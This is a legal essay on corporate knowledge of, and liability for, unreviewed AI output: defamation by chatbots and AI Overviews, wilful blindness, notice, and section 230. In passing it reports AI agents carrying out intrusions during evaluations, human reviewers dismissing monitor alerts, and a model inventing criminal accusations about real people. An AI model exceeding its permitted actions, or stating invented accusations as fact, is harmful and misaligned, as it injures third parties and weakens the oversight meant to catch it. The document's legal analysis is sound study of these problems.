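Suppose again that an agent publishes 1,000 reviews, ten of which contain a serious falsehood. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the accurate reviews. Of the roughly 59 reviews flagged, nine are false, or about 15 per cent. A manager who sees the builder's review on the list and doesn't open it is still far from being aware of a high probability that it is false. But the manager could read all 59 in an afternoon, so ignoring them looks careless, and might be reckless if the manager understood what the alerts meant.

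*United States v. Wilson* (2021), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is the leading American decision on an automated match that no employee had checked. Google's software compared email attachments with the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that its employees had previously classified as child sexual abuse material. Four of Wilson's attachments matched. Without any employee opening them, Google sent them with an automated report to a national clearing house, which passed them to the police. An investigator opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

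The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Police may therefore repeat a search that a private party has made, as long as they do not go significantly further. The Ninth Circuit held that the investigator had gone further, because the report gave only a general category for the images and opening them revealed exactly what they showed. Two other federal appeals courts had already allowed similar searches, reasoning that a match left little doubt about a file's contents.

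*Wilson* therefore supports the claim that a person who looks at a file can learn more than a program's match reveals, but it does not establish that Google didn't know what Wilson had sent. The court was deciding how much privacy Wilson still had against the police, and nobody was suing or prosecuting Google. A separate federal statute requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but does not require them to search for it. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a match amounts to actual knowledge.

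Applying the case to generated text raises a further difficulty. The software matched Wilson's image to one that a Google employee had previously viewed, so the match was based on human knowledge. When a classifier flags a sentence that an AI agent has just written, no person has seen or judged it.

### Complaints that software answers

Complaints come from people outside the company, who have usually identified the exact problem. Courts have long given legal effect to some messages that nobody had read. In *The Brimnes* (1974), an English case, shipowners sent a telex withdrawing their ship from the company that had hired it. The telex reached the company's machine during office hours, but nobody noticed it until the next morning. The Court of Appeal held that the notice took effect when it arrived.

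The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and many other business dealings in the United States, distinguishes knowledge from notice. "Knowledge" means actual knowledge, whereas a person can have "notice" of a fact because a message about it has reached their place of business. The Code treats an organisation as having received a notice, at the latest, when the right employee would have seen it if the organisation had taken due care. Due care means having reasonable routines for passing on important information and reasonably following them.

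In the invented case of the review website, the firm learned of the false conviction on the ninth day. Suppose the builder had complained on the second day, and a customer-service program had sent an apology and closed the complaint without alerting anyone. By analogy with these commercial rules, the firm would have had notice from the second day or soon after, though actual knowledge only from the ninth. Whether the earlier date matters depends on the claim, and publishers and hosting services have their own rules on this. The firm would find it hard to argue that it was reasonable to have software close every accusation unread.

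Once an employee reads the complaint, the rules of attribution determine whether the company knows what the employee knows. But an employee may read a warning without believing it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed alerts from Anthropic's monitors about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who honestly thinks an alert is mistaken does not know the fact it points to, though he may have been careless in rejecting the alert.

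Delay is much harder to excuse once somebody has read a warning and believed it. Anthropic notified the victims it could reach three days after identifying the July intrusions, and took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the tip. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that a White House group responded to the false tip by warning AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", though this was a political warning and set no new legal deadline.

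### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, an operator can sometimes be liable for what it never reads, though the doctrine is narrower than its name suggests. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), which concerned a deep fryer.

SEB had a US patent on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one locally and "copied all but its cosmetic features" for an American competitor, as quoted in Foley's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*. Pentalpha then got an opinion from an American patent lawyer that it was free to sell the product, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge.

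Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, a defendant must subjectively believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices thought a jury could find both in the conduct of Pentalpha's chief executive, who understood patents, had chosen to copy a fryer sold overseas, which was unlikely to carry US patent markings, and had withheld from the lawyer the fact most likely to lead him to the patent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and the standard might extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented, objecting that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

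Merely failing to read records usually satisfies neither part of the test. The lower court in *Global-Tech* had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk as sufficient. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may be well short of a high probability, and an indifferent person makes no active effort to stay ignorant. An operator whose staff neglected to open the logs is, at worst, indifferent. Even deliberate avoidance would not be enough if its staff expected only 1 per cent of the reviews to be false.

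The position changes if an engineer reads the first twenty reviews, finds invented convictions in fifteen, and sets the remaining logs to delete themselves every night. He now has reason to believe that most reviews are false, and if he does believe it, he has taken a deliberate step to avoid finding out which ones. It is less clear how a court should treat someone who knows that an alert is probably correct and leaves it unopened. That person meets the first requirement, but it is awkward to describe doing nothing as "deliberate actions".

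### Recklessness as knowledge: the False Claims Act

Congress sometimes makes the mental element easier to prove by defining knowledge broadly. Under the False Claims Act, the main federal statute against overcharging the government, a person acts "knowingly" if he has actual knowledge of the information, or acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud.

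The Supreme Court explained this definition in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistle-blowers alleged that two pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices to government health programmes as their "usual and customary" prices, while charging many customers much less. The lower courts had ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read the phrase as covering the full prices, whatever the chains themselves thought. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that knowledge depends on what the defendants believed when they submitted the claims. A defendant who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk that a claim is false acts "knowingly".

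Suppose a hospital's software converts doctors' notes into bills and sends them to the government without review. A finance manager tests a sample, finds that 8 per cent of the bills overcharge, and leaves the software running because fixing it would be expensive. Nobody at the hospital knows that any particular unsampled bill is false, and 8 per cent is too low for wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*. But the manager is knowingly taking a substantial risk with a poor justification, so the False Claims Act would probably apply. General knowledge of an error rate, which helped the claimant so little in *Walters*, could be enough here.

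*SuperValu* would help the government less if nobody at the hospital had ever thought about billing errors. The decision emphasises what the defendant actually believed, which favours a defendant who was oblivious, and the Court expressly left open whether a risk can be so obvious that failing to notice it is reckless under the Act. While that question remains open, a hospital that never tested its software may be better off than one that tested it and did nothing about the results.

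Once somebody has produced a list of suspect bills, it is hard for a hospital to deny knowing about them. In *Kane v. Healthfirst* (2015), a software error had caused hospitals in New York to bill Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for money they were not owed. An employee, Robert Kane, emailed his managers a list of more than 900 suspect claims. The hospital group dismissed him days later and took about two years to finish repaying the money. Identifying an overpayment starts a 60-day deadline for returning it, but the group argued that it had not "identified" any because Kane's list was only preliminary. A federal trial judge disagreed and let the case proceed, holding that an overpayment is identified once the recipient is on notice that it may exist.

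### Does monitoring create liability?

These cases seem to support the uncomfortable advice that operators should avoid looking at their records. Where liability depends on specific knowledge, an operator whose staff read nothing will usually lack that knowledge. Every alert an employee opens creates dated evidence that a particular person knew a particular fact, and a claimant's lawyers can demand it in litigation. Anthropic's July review produced a detailed account of intrusions that at least two of the victims had not noticed. Without the review, those victims might never have known that they had anyone to sue.

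The argument is sound, but it mostly applies to an operator that finds a problem and then does nothing. Discovering an intrusion after it is over does not make it a knowing one. In the example of the 1,000 reviews, an operator that checks its alerts finds nine of the ten falsehoods and can take them down. Under a rule requiring actual knowledge, checking leaves it worse off only if it then keeps some of those nine online.

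A small firm could receive more alerts than its staff can handle, and the backlog would hurt its defense in court. The firm could respond by restricting the agent. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

Negligence is the best reply to the advice not to look, because a claimant can argue that the failure to monitor was itself careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecasts. The owners' ignorance of the forecasts was no excuse, because they should have had the equipment to receive them. A claimant against an operator could also cite Anthropic's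 conclusion that real-time monitoring of the test logs "would have helped to surface the problem sooner". That conclusion suggests that monitoring was practical, though it doesn't prove negligence, since hindsight makes many precautions look obvious.

Wilful blindness is a weak reply to an operator that leaves its records unread, because it requires a belief that wrongdoing is highly probable. It mainly threatens an operator that already expects to find serious wrongdoing and dismantles its monitoring for that reason. An email proposing to switch off the alerts "so that we don't have knowledge" would be strong evidence of a deliberate step to avoid knowledge, but the claimant would still have to show what the sender believed the alerts would reveal.

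Some operators cannot legally avoid keeping records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to build in automatic event logging, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A site that reviews local builders would probably not be classed as high-risk. In American federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

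In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies that test or deploy AI agents with reduced safeguards to record their assessment of the risk, the containment measures they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence to an allegation of recklessness. It would also prove that the company had noticed the risk, which is half of what a claimant has to show, so its value depends on whether the precautions it describes were reasonable and were carried out.

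## Defamation by automated text

Defamation law protects people and businesses against false statements that damage their reputation. A claimant has to show that the statement referred to them, that it would lower them in other people's eyes, and that the defendant published it, meaning they communicated it to at least one person other than the claimant. In England and Australia, a defendant who says the statement is true has to prove it. In the United States, a claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false and that the defendant was at fault.

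A company sued over unreviewed output can therefore argue that it did not publish the text, or that it was not at fault. The second argument is much weaker in England, where the traditional rule did not require fault. In *E. Hulton & Co v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about an imaginary churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister had the same name. The House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750 in damages, although it assumed that the writer and editor had not had him in mind. OpenAI's plea in *Walters* that it had "no knowledge of Plaintiff" would not have been a defence under that rule. Later English statutes protect some innocent distributors, but not a business that issues its own material to the public, so such a business has more reason to argue that it did not publish the text.

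### Words that nobody at the company saw

Google successfully denied publishing the words in its search results in *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). The claimant sold distance-learning courses, and users of an American web forum had called one of them a scam. Google's search results repeated the accusation in a snippet, the short extract that appears under a link. Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the snippet. Earlier English authority required knowing involvement in publishing the relevant words, and no Google employee had taken part in the search, which software ran automatically on terms typed by a user. He reached the same conclusion for the period after the school complained, partly because Google could block particular web addresses but could not readily stop the same words from appearing at others.

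His reasoning relied on there being no human input, but it also mattered that the words came from someone else's forum. When a language model composes the accusation, an English defendant can still argue that no human was involved, but cannot attribute the words to another author.

In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave much less weight to the absence of human involvement. When people typed the name of a businessman who sold food supplements, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". The court treated these suggestions as Google's own content, whether or not Google knew about them, because its program had processed earlier users' searches and formed the combinations. Google was therefore responsible for them in principle, but to limit this liability, the court required it to act only once it knew of a possible infringement.

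Australian courts also look at what the company set its software up to do. Milorad Trkulja, who was shot in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, found that Google displayed his photograph among those of the city's gangsters. He sued and won in 2012. The trial judge reasoned that Google intended to publish whatever its automated systems produced in response to a search, because it had designed them to do so. When Trkulja sued again over later results, the High Court of Australia let the claim proceed in *Trkulja v Google* (2018). The court considered it strongly arguable that Google had intentionally participated in communicating the results.

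*Google v Defteros* (2022) limited who counts as a publisher. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued over a search result that linked to an old newspaper article about him. Google had left the result in place after a complaint. Five of the seven High Court judges held that Google had not published the article by linking to it. But the case concerned the linked article, none of which Google had written, so the decision would give little help to an operator whose own agent wrote the page.

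### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court applied these ideas to AI Overviews, the answers that a language model writes and Google displays above its search results. The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

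In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to anyone who typed the shop's name. Selecting the suggestion produced an overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overview described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about other companies, never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies.

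The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They completed the form. On 10 February a search still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and was therefore liable, at most, for ignoring an obvious violation. The overview summarised and evaluated the search results in new wording and under new headings, and it included claims that appeared in none of them. Google alone had chosen to offer the system and could influence its algorithms. The court also reasoned that the owners of the linked websites had never made the false statements, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the victim of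 a less obvious falsehood would have no adequate remedy against anyone.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from German press law, which protects people against a false headline even if a careful reader could find the truth inside the paper. The overview was complete in itself and gave no indication that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link. This reasoning is a good response to the argument about links, but a case with a prominent warning beside the text could be decided differently.

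The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention for its managers. It refused to restrain the claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm, which it did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. It also refused to restrain the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which it said neither overview contained, although the screenshot reproduced in LG München I ends with almost exactly those words. Google has to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The ruling is provisional, and Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google intended to appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

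The judges did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew, because under German law a court can order a person who causes an interference with a protected right to stop, even if that person is not at fault. Damages would normally require intent or negligence. The court also left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, described the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

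Other German rulings suggest that the theory depends heavily on what the overview contains. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the text was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these overviews largely stayed within the search results, with a link for each statement, and that users would see them as a search format. The Berlin court also applied a different test: whether Google had used the brand in its own commercial communication.

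The small firm in the invented case could hardly use Google's argument, even if the appeal succeeds. Its agent publishes finished reviews on the firm's own website, under the firm's name. The reviews have no outside author, and the firm does not help people find other sites.

The lack of a human author can weaken a defence. The Munich court treated some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects strongly. But it gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinions and they expressed nobody's conviction. English law could produce a similar result. Its statutory defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and its public-interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. An operator that has never seen a review will struggle to show that it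 held any belief about it. In *Designtechnica*, the court treated the lack of human involvement as a reason not to hold Google responsible, but it could defeat these defences.

### Fault in American law

The United States Supreme Court moved away from the strict English rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over errors in a civil-rights advertisement. The Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. It later extended this rule to other public figures. In 1968 it explained that a publisher is reckless if it actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true and published it anyway.

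The *Times* had news stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that their presence did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because the state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. The theory of collective knowledge therefore fits defamation poorly. The holding also limits how far a claimant can rely on a log that nobody opened to prove knowledge.

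*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) set the rule for defamation claims by private individuals. A magazine had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a Leninist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court let each state choose its own standard for such claims, as long as it did not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence. When the subject is of public concern, a claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but punitive damages and damages presumed without proof of harm require proof of actual malice.

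A local builder is normally a private figure, so under *Gertz* he would have to prove that the review website was careless, but not that anyone there doubted the story about his conviction.

### Why Walters lost

Walters failed on each of these requirements and on whether the statement was defamatory. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first responded that it could not open the link, but when he persisted, it produced a summary containing the embezzlement accusation. Riehl soon established that the accusation was untrue.

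The Georgia court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, and he had material that contradicted the answer. The court also relied on the fact that he had not believed the output. A year later, the Delaware Superior Court considered the ruling and observed that Delaware law does not require actual belief.

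Walters did not challenge OpenAI's expert on negligence, so he had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The judge also considered Walters a public figure because he hosted a nationally broadcast radio programme. He therefore had to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence of it.

Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no damage. He could not rely on presumed damages without showing actual malice, and Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Any one of the main grounds would have been enough to defeat his claim.

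The disclaimer in *Walters*, which developers tend to cite, was only one part of an unusual conversation. Riehl knew the subject, had documents that contradicted the output, and had just seen ChatGPT admit that it could not do what he asked. A customer who finds the builder's review through a search has none of this information. A line at the foot of the page saying that AI-generated reviews may contain mistakes gives her no reason to doubt a specific sentence about a fraud conviction. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues more broadly that a publisher cannot escape liability for a factual allegation merely by adding that it might be wrong. Otherwise, newspapers would print such a disclaimer on every page. A disclaimer also helps prove that the company knew its system made errors in general, though not that it knew about a particular one.

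### Starbuck and the earlier warnings

Robert Starbuck's suit against Google is a better test of fault, because he complained before the statements he is suing over. According to the complaint, as the Delaware Superior Court summarized it, in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. On 13 December he complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him that day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

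Starbuck sent further written complaints to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 outputs in the lawsuit date from 14 August to 17 October. They include false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the claim without a trial. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations and ask only whether success is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility test in federal courts. The introduction to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the case featuring Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as "unusually permissive". The judge had not been given the letters to the legal department. She held that they might have identified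 the same 22 statements, that they might have reached the people who police Google's AI outputs, and that those people might have been able to act and chosen not to. If Starbuck proves all three, he will have evidence of actual malice.

Google objected that its lawyers are not its engineers. The judge was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the group responsible for policing the outputs, particularly because running an AI product is "certainly a team effort". The rule in *Sullivan* depends on somebody in the organisation being responsible for the publication, as an editor is for an article. If Google could successfully argue that no lawyer, manager or engineer was responsible for the overview of Starbuck, nobody could be found to have acted with actual malice, however many warnings the company received.

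The judge also allowed a much weaker theory to proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge called the first claim "sensational" but would not disregard it before seeing any evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this use of an AI's statements as a new way of trying to prove actual malice. Such statements deserve little weight unless Google's records support them, because a language model can produce a confident account of its own design in the same way that it produces a false criminal record. The precision of the user count does not make it more reliable.

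Discovery, when each side must disclose its documents, should establish what the letters contained, who read them and what those people did. The judge also left for later proceedings the questions of what disclaimers readers saw, who the readers were, and how Starbuck obtained the supposed admissions. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is much harder than what he has done so far.

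### Claimants with lost customers

A lawsuit by the solar contractor LTL LED, which trades as Wolf River Electric, could test the negligence standard more directly. In *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), filed in a Minnesota state court, the company alleges that Google falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. No government had ever sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to the complaint, former customers said they had found reports on Google of a settlement over deceptive sales practices.

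Those customers apparently believed what they read and took their business elsewhere, so Wolf River has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. If the courts treat the company as a private figure, it can recover its actual losses by proving negligence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Google is liable.

James Keene, a former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence, citing a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Google may have confused him with the prisoner he had informed on. In September 2026 a federal judge allowed part of his claim to proceed. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that AI Overviews still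 contained false claims about him in late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

### Fault for one sentence among thousands

Volokh accepts that the Constitution rules out strict liability for most of these claims, but sees two ways to establish fault. A company that learns of a specific false output and lets its system keep producing it may be acting with actual malice. A private claimant could also argue that the company was negligent in designing the system, for example by not having it check that a quotation attributed to a newspaper exists. The negligence argument does not require anyone at the company to have heard of the claimant.

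Negligent design fits unreviewed output well because people controlled the design, even though no one reviewed the output. After *Walters*, proof that the system makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. The claimant must identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented this falsehood. A program that searches for an attributed quotation is a convincing example, because it costs little to run and the result is usually clear. Arguing that the model should have been more accurate is much less convincing.

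An overall error rate is a poor measure of what the operator knew, because errors tend to cluster. Take the 1,000 reviews again, ten of which contain a serious falsehood. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 mention a criminal conviction, and the agent invented eight of those convictions. A review chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious falsehood, but a conviction mentioned in a review has a 40 per cent chance of being invented. An employee who had seen those figures would have good reason to doubt every conviction the agent reported, including the builder's. If she actually had such doubts and published anyway, even a public figure could argue that she was reckless.

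For negligence, the builder need only show that a careful operator would have measured or suspected this. Holding 20 reviews for a person to check would take little time, and the harm that a false report of a conviction can do easily justifies it. The same argument would be much harder to make about an error in a restaurant's opening hours, which is one reason courts should not treat a model's overall accuracy as the answer to every claim.

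### Stopping a repetition

A complaint gives the company notice that a statement may be false, but does not prove that it is. People regularly deny true stories, and American courts do not treat a denial alone as proof that a newspaper knew it was wrong. A newspaper can go back to its reporter and her sources, but the operator of a language model often has nothing comparable. If it looks for a supporting document and finds none, it has little reason to keep believing the output. Imposing liability after notice may also lead companies to remove true statements, because granting every removal request is cheaper than investigating each one.

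American courts also generally assess actual malice at the time of publication, and most treat a web page as published once, when it first appears. If the review website posted the builder's review on the first day and received his complaint on the ninth, leaving the page online would not necessarily make the original publication malicious. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's refusal to print a retraction was not enough to establish actual malice, although the Delaware Superior Court noted that other courts have inferred malice from such a refusal. A chatbot, however, composes a new answer for each user. Each answer is arguably a new publication, so anything the company learned before that answer appeared counts against it. The same would apply if the review agent rewrote the builder's page every night.

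A trained model doesn't store a false statement as a single entry that an engineer can delete, the way a publisher can delete a web page. The model may repeat the accusation in different words or in response to a different question. Companies can instead filter the model's output before it reaches the reader. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped expose. This kind of filter reliably blocks the exact name, but it also blocks true statements about that person and anyone else with the same name.

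A narrower filter could look only for allegations of crime about a particular person, but it would miss some. If 5,000 people a month ask about him and the model would repeat the falsehood to 10 per cent of them without a filter, one that catches 98 per cent of the repetitions would still let ten people a month read it. A company that installed and tested such a filter would be hard to call reckless. One that sent an automatic reply and changed nothing would have a far weaker defence.

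The Munich court granted an injunction despite this technical difficulty. By the time it ruled, the original overviews had disappeared, and a newer one warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. But Google had not given a binding promise to stop, and the court found that its algorithms might display the statements again. If they did, Google's fault would matter, because German courts impose a fine for breaching such an order only if the breach was culpable. The publishers could then ask what Google had done to prevent the repetition, and Google would have to explain whether its precautions were good enough.

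## Platform safe harbours that turn on knowledge

If a user had posted the accusation against the Munich publishers on an internet forum, the forum's owner could have relied on a statutory safe harbour. Legislatures let sites publish posts without review because a site that receives a million a day cannot read them all first. In return, some legislatures require a site to remove unlawful material once its operator knows about it.

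Early American cases gave online services a reason not to review the content they carried. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for CompuServe in a libel case about a newsletter that it carried but had never reviewed. Four years later a New York judge held that its rival Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive language. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services whether or not they moderate.

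### Section 230 and the author of the words

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", whether or not the service or user knew about the information. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted fake advertisements that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared. The Fourth Circuit still ruled for AOL, reasoning that if a complaint created liability, services would delete whatever anybody complained about.

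The protection depends instead on who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as a person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. Because of the words "in part", a post can have two providers, and a service that is one of them has no protection for that post.

The Ninth Circuit explained what counts as development in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people looking for flatmates. As the Daily Journal recounts, it made subscribers disclose protected characteristics in a drop-down menu before they could use the service. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to the content's alleged illegality, and that the compulsory questions did so. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, even where subscribers had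 written discriminatory demands in it, because it hadn't asked for them. The court said that an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a work of art makes a material contribution, but one who only corrects the message's spelling does not.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) narrowed the protection in a different way. A ten-year-old girl died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. A user had made the video, but the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's selection of posts as expression under the First Amendment.

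Other courts disagree. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey, cites Second and Ninth Circuit decisions from 2019 that protected recommendation algorithms, and notes that *Moody* did not address section 230. A New York appeal court also protected them in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), warning that the alternative was effectively unlimited liability for other people's content, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. These courts have the better argument. A newspaper's choice of which readers' letters to print is its own expression, but the readers still wrote the letters, and Congress passed section 230 to protect choices like Prodigy's.

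### Does it cover generated text?

A court can reject *Anderson* and still refuse to protect a language model's output, because composing a sentence is a much larger contribution than recommending one. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, present the argument for protection, which is that a generative tool's output depends on the user's prompt and the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. This is persuasive when the user supplies the falsehood. If somebody tells a chatbot to write a letter accusing a neighbour of theft, the chatbot adds only the prose. The argument does not help a developer in a case like *Walters*, where the journalist asked for a summary of a lawsuit and ChatGPT added a false allegation of embezzlement.

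A developer could also argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, but courts have not always accepted that argument even for simpler compilations. Eric Goldman's blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was a provider of the dossiers it sold. An invented conviction would be harder for the developer to defend than a dossier, because no outside source contained the conviction.

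Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote section 230, thinks it does not protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, GZERO Media reported. The statute defines an information content provider as a person or entity. Software is neither, so the provider has to be somebody behind the chatbot, although Reason describes the chatbot itself as the provider.

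The small firm in the invented case would probably fail if it argued that the model's developer provided the false review and that the firm was only a user of the developer's service. The obstacle is the words "in part", because the firm chose the subject, wrote the instructions, scheduled the run and put the result on its own website.

As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether section 230 covers text that a model composed. OpenAI did not rely on section 230 in *Walters*. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a March 2026 decision by a federal trial court in California about advertisements for a fraudulent scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock.

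The victims alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which writes and illustrates variations on an advertiser's message. When a Reuters journalist tested it by requesting an advertisement about making 10 per cent a week, the tool added its own pitch to people tired of living pay cheque to pay cheque, promising steady weekly income from a "proven system". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Seeborg's conclusion that the scammers had inspired this language, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". If the victims could prove that the tool had produced the fraudulent text, section 230 would not protect Meta.

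On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Financial professionals alleged that Meta had spread advertisements falsely showing them endorsing such stocks. They alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and the judge held that section 230 protected that amplification. He therefore distinguished between distributing a scammer's words and adding to them.

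### What Meta's software "knew"

Besides invoking Section 230, Meta argued in *Bouck* that it did not know of the fraud. Under California law, a person is liable for aiding a fraud only if they know of the particular wrong, and Judge Seeborg accepted that general knowledge of scams on the platform would not be enough. But Meta's review system had approved these advertisements, and he thought them so ridiculous that a jury could infer actual knowledge from the approval. Meta replied that the review was largely automated. The judge called this "confounding" and held that Meta could not plead ignorance "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass".

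Tushnet's blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) objects that Meta lacked specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalises the company for using automated review when it could have chosen no review at all. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) argues that the judge was either deciding when a machine knows something or treating automation as wilful blindness, but analysed neither properly.

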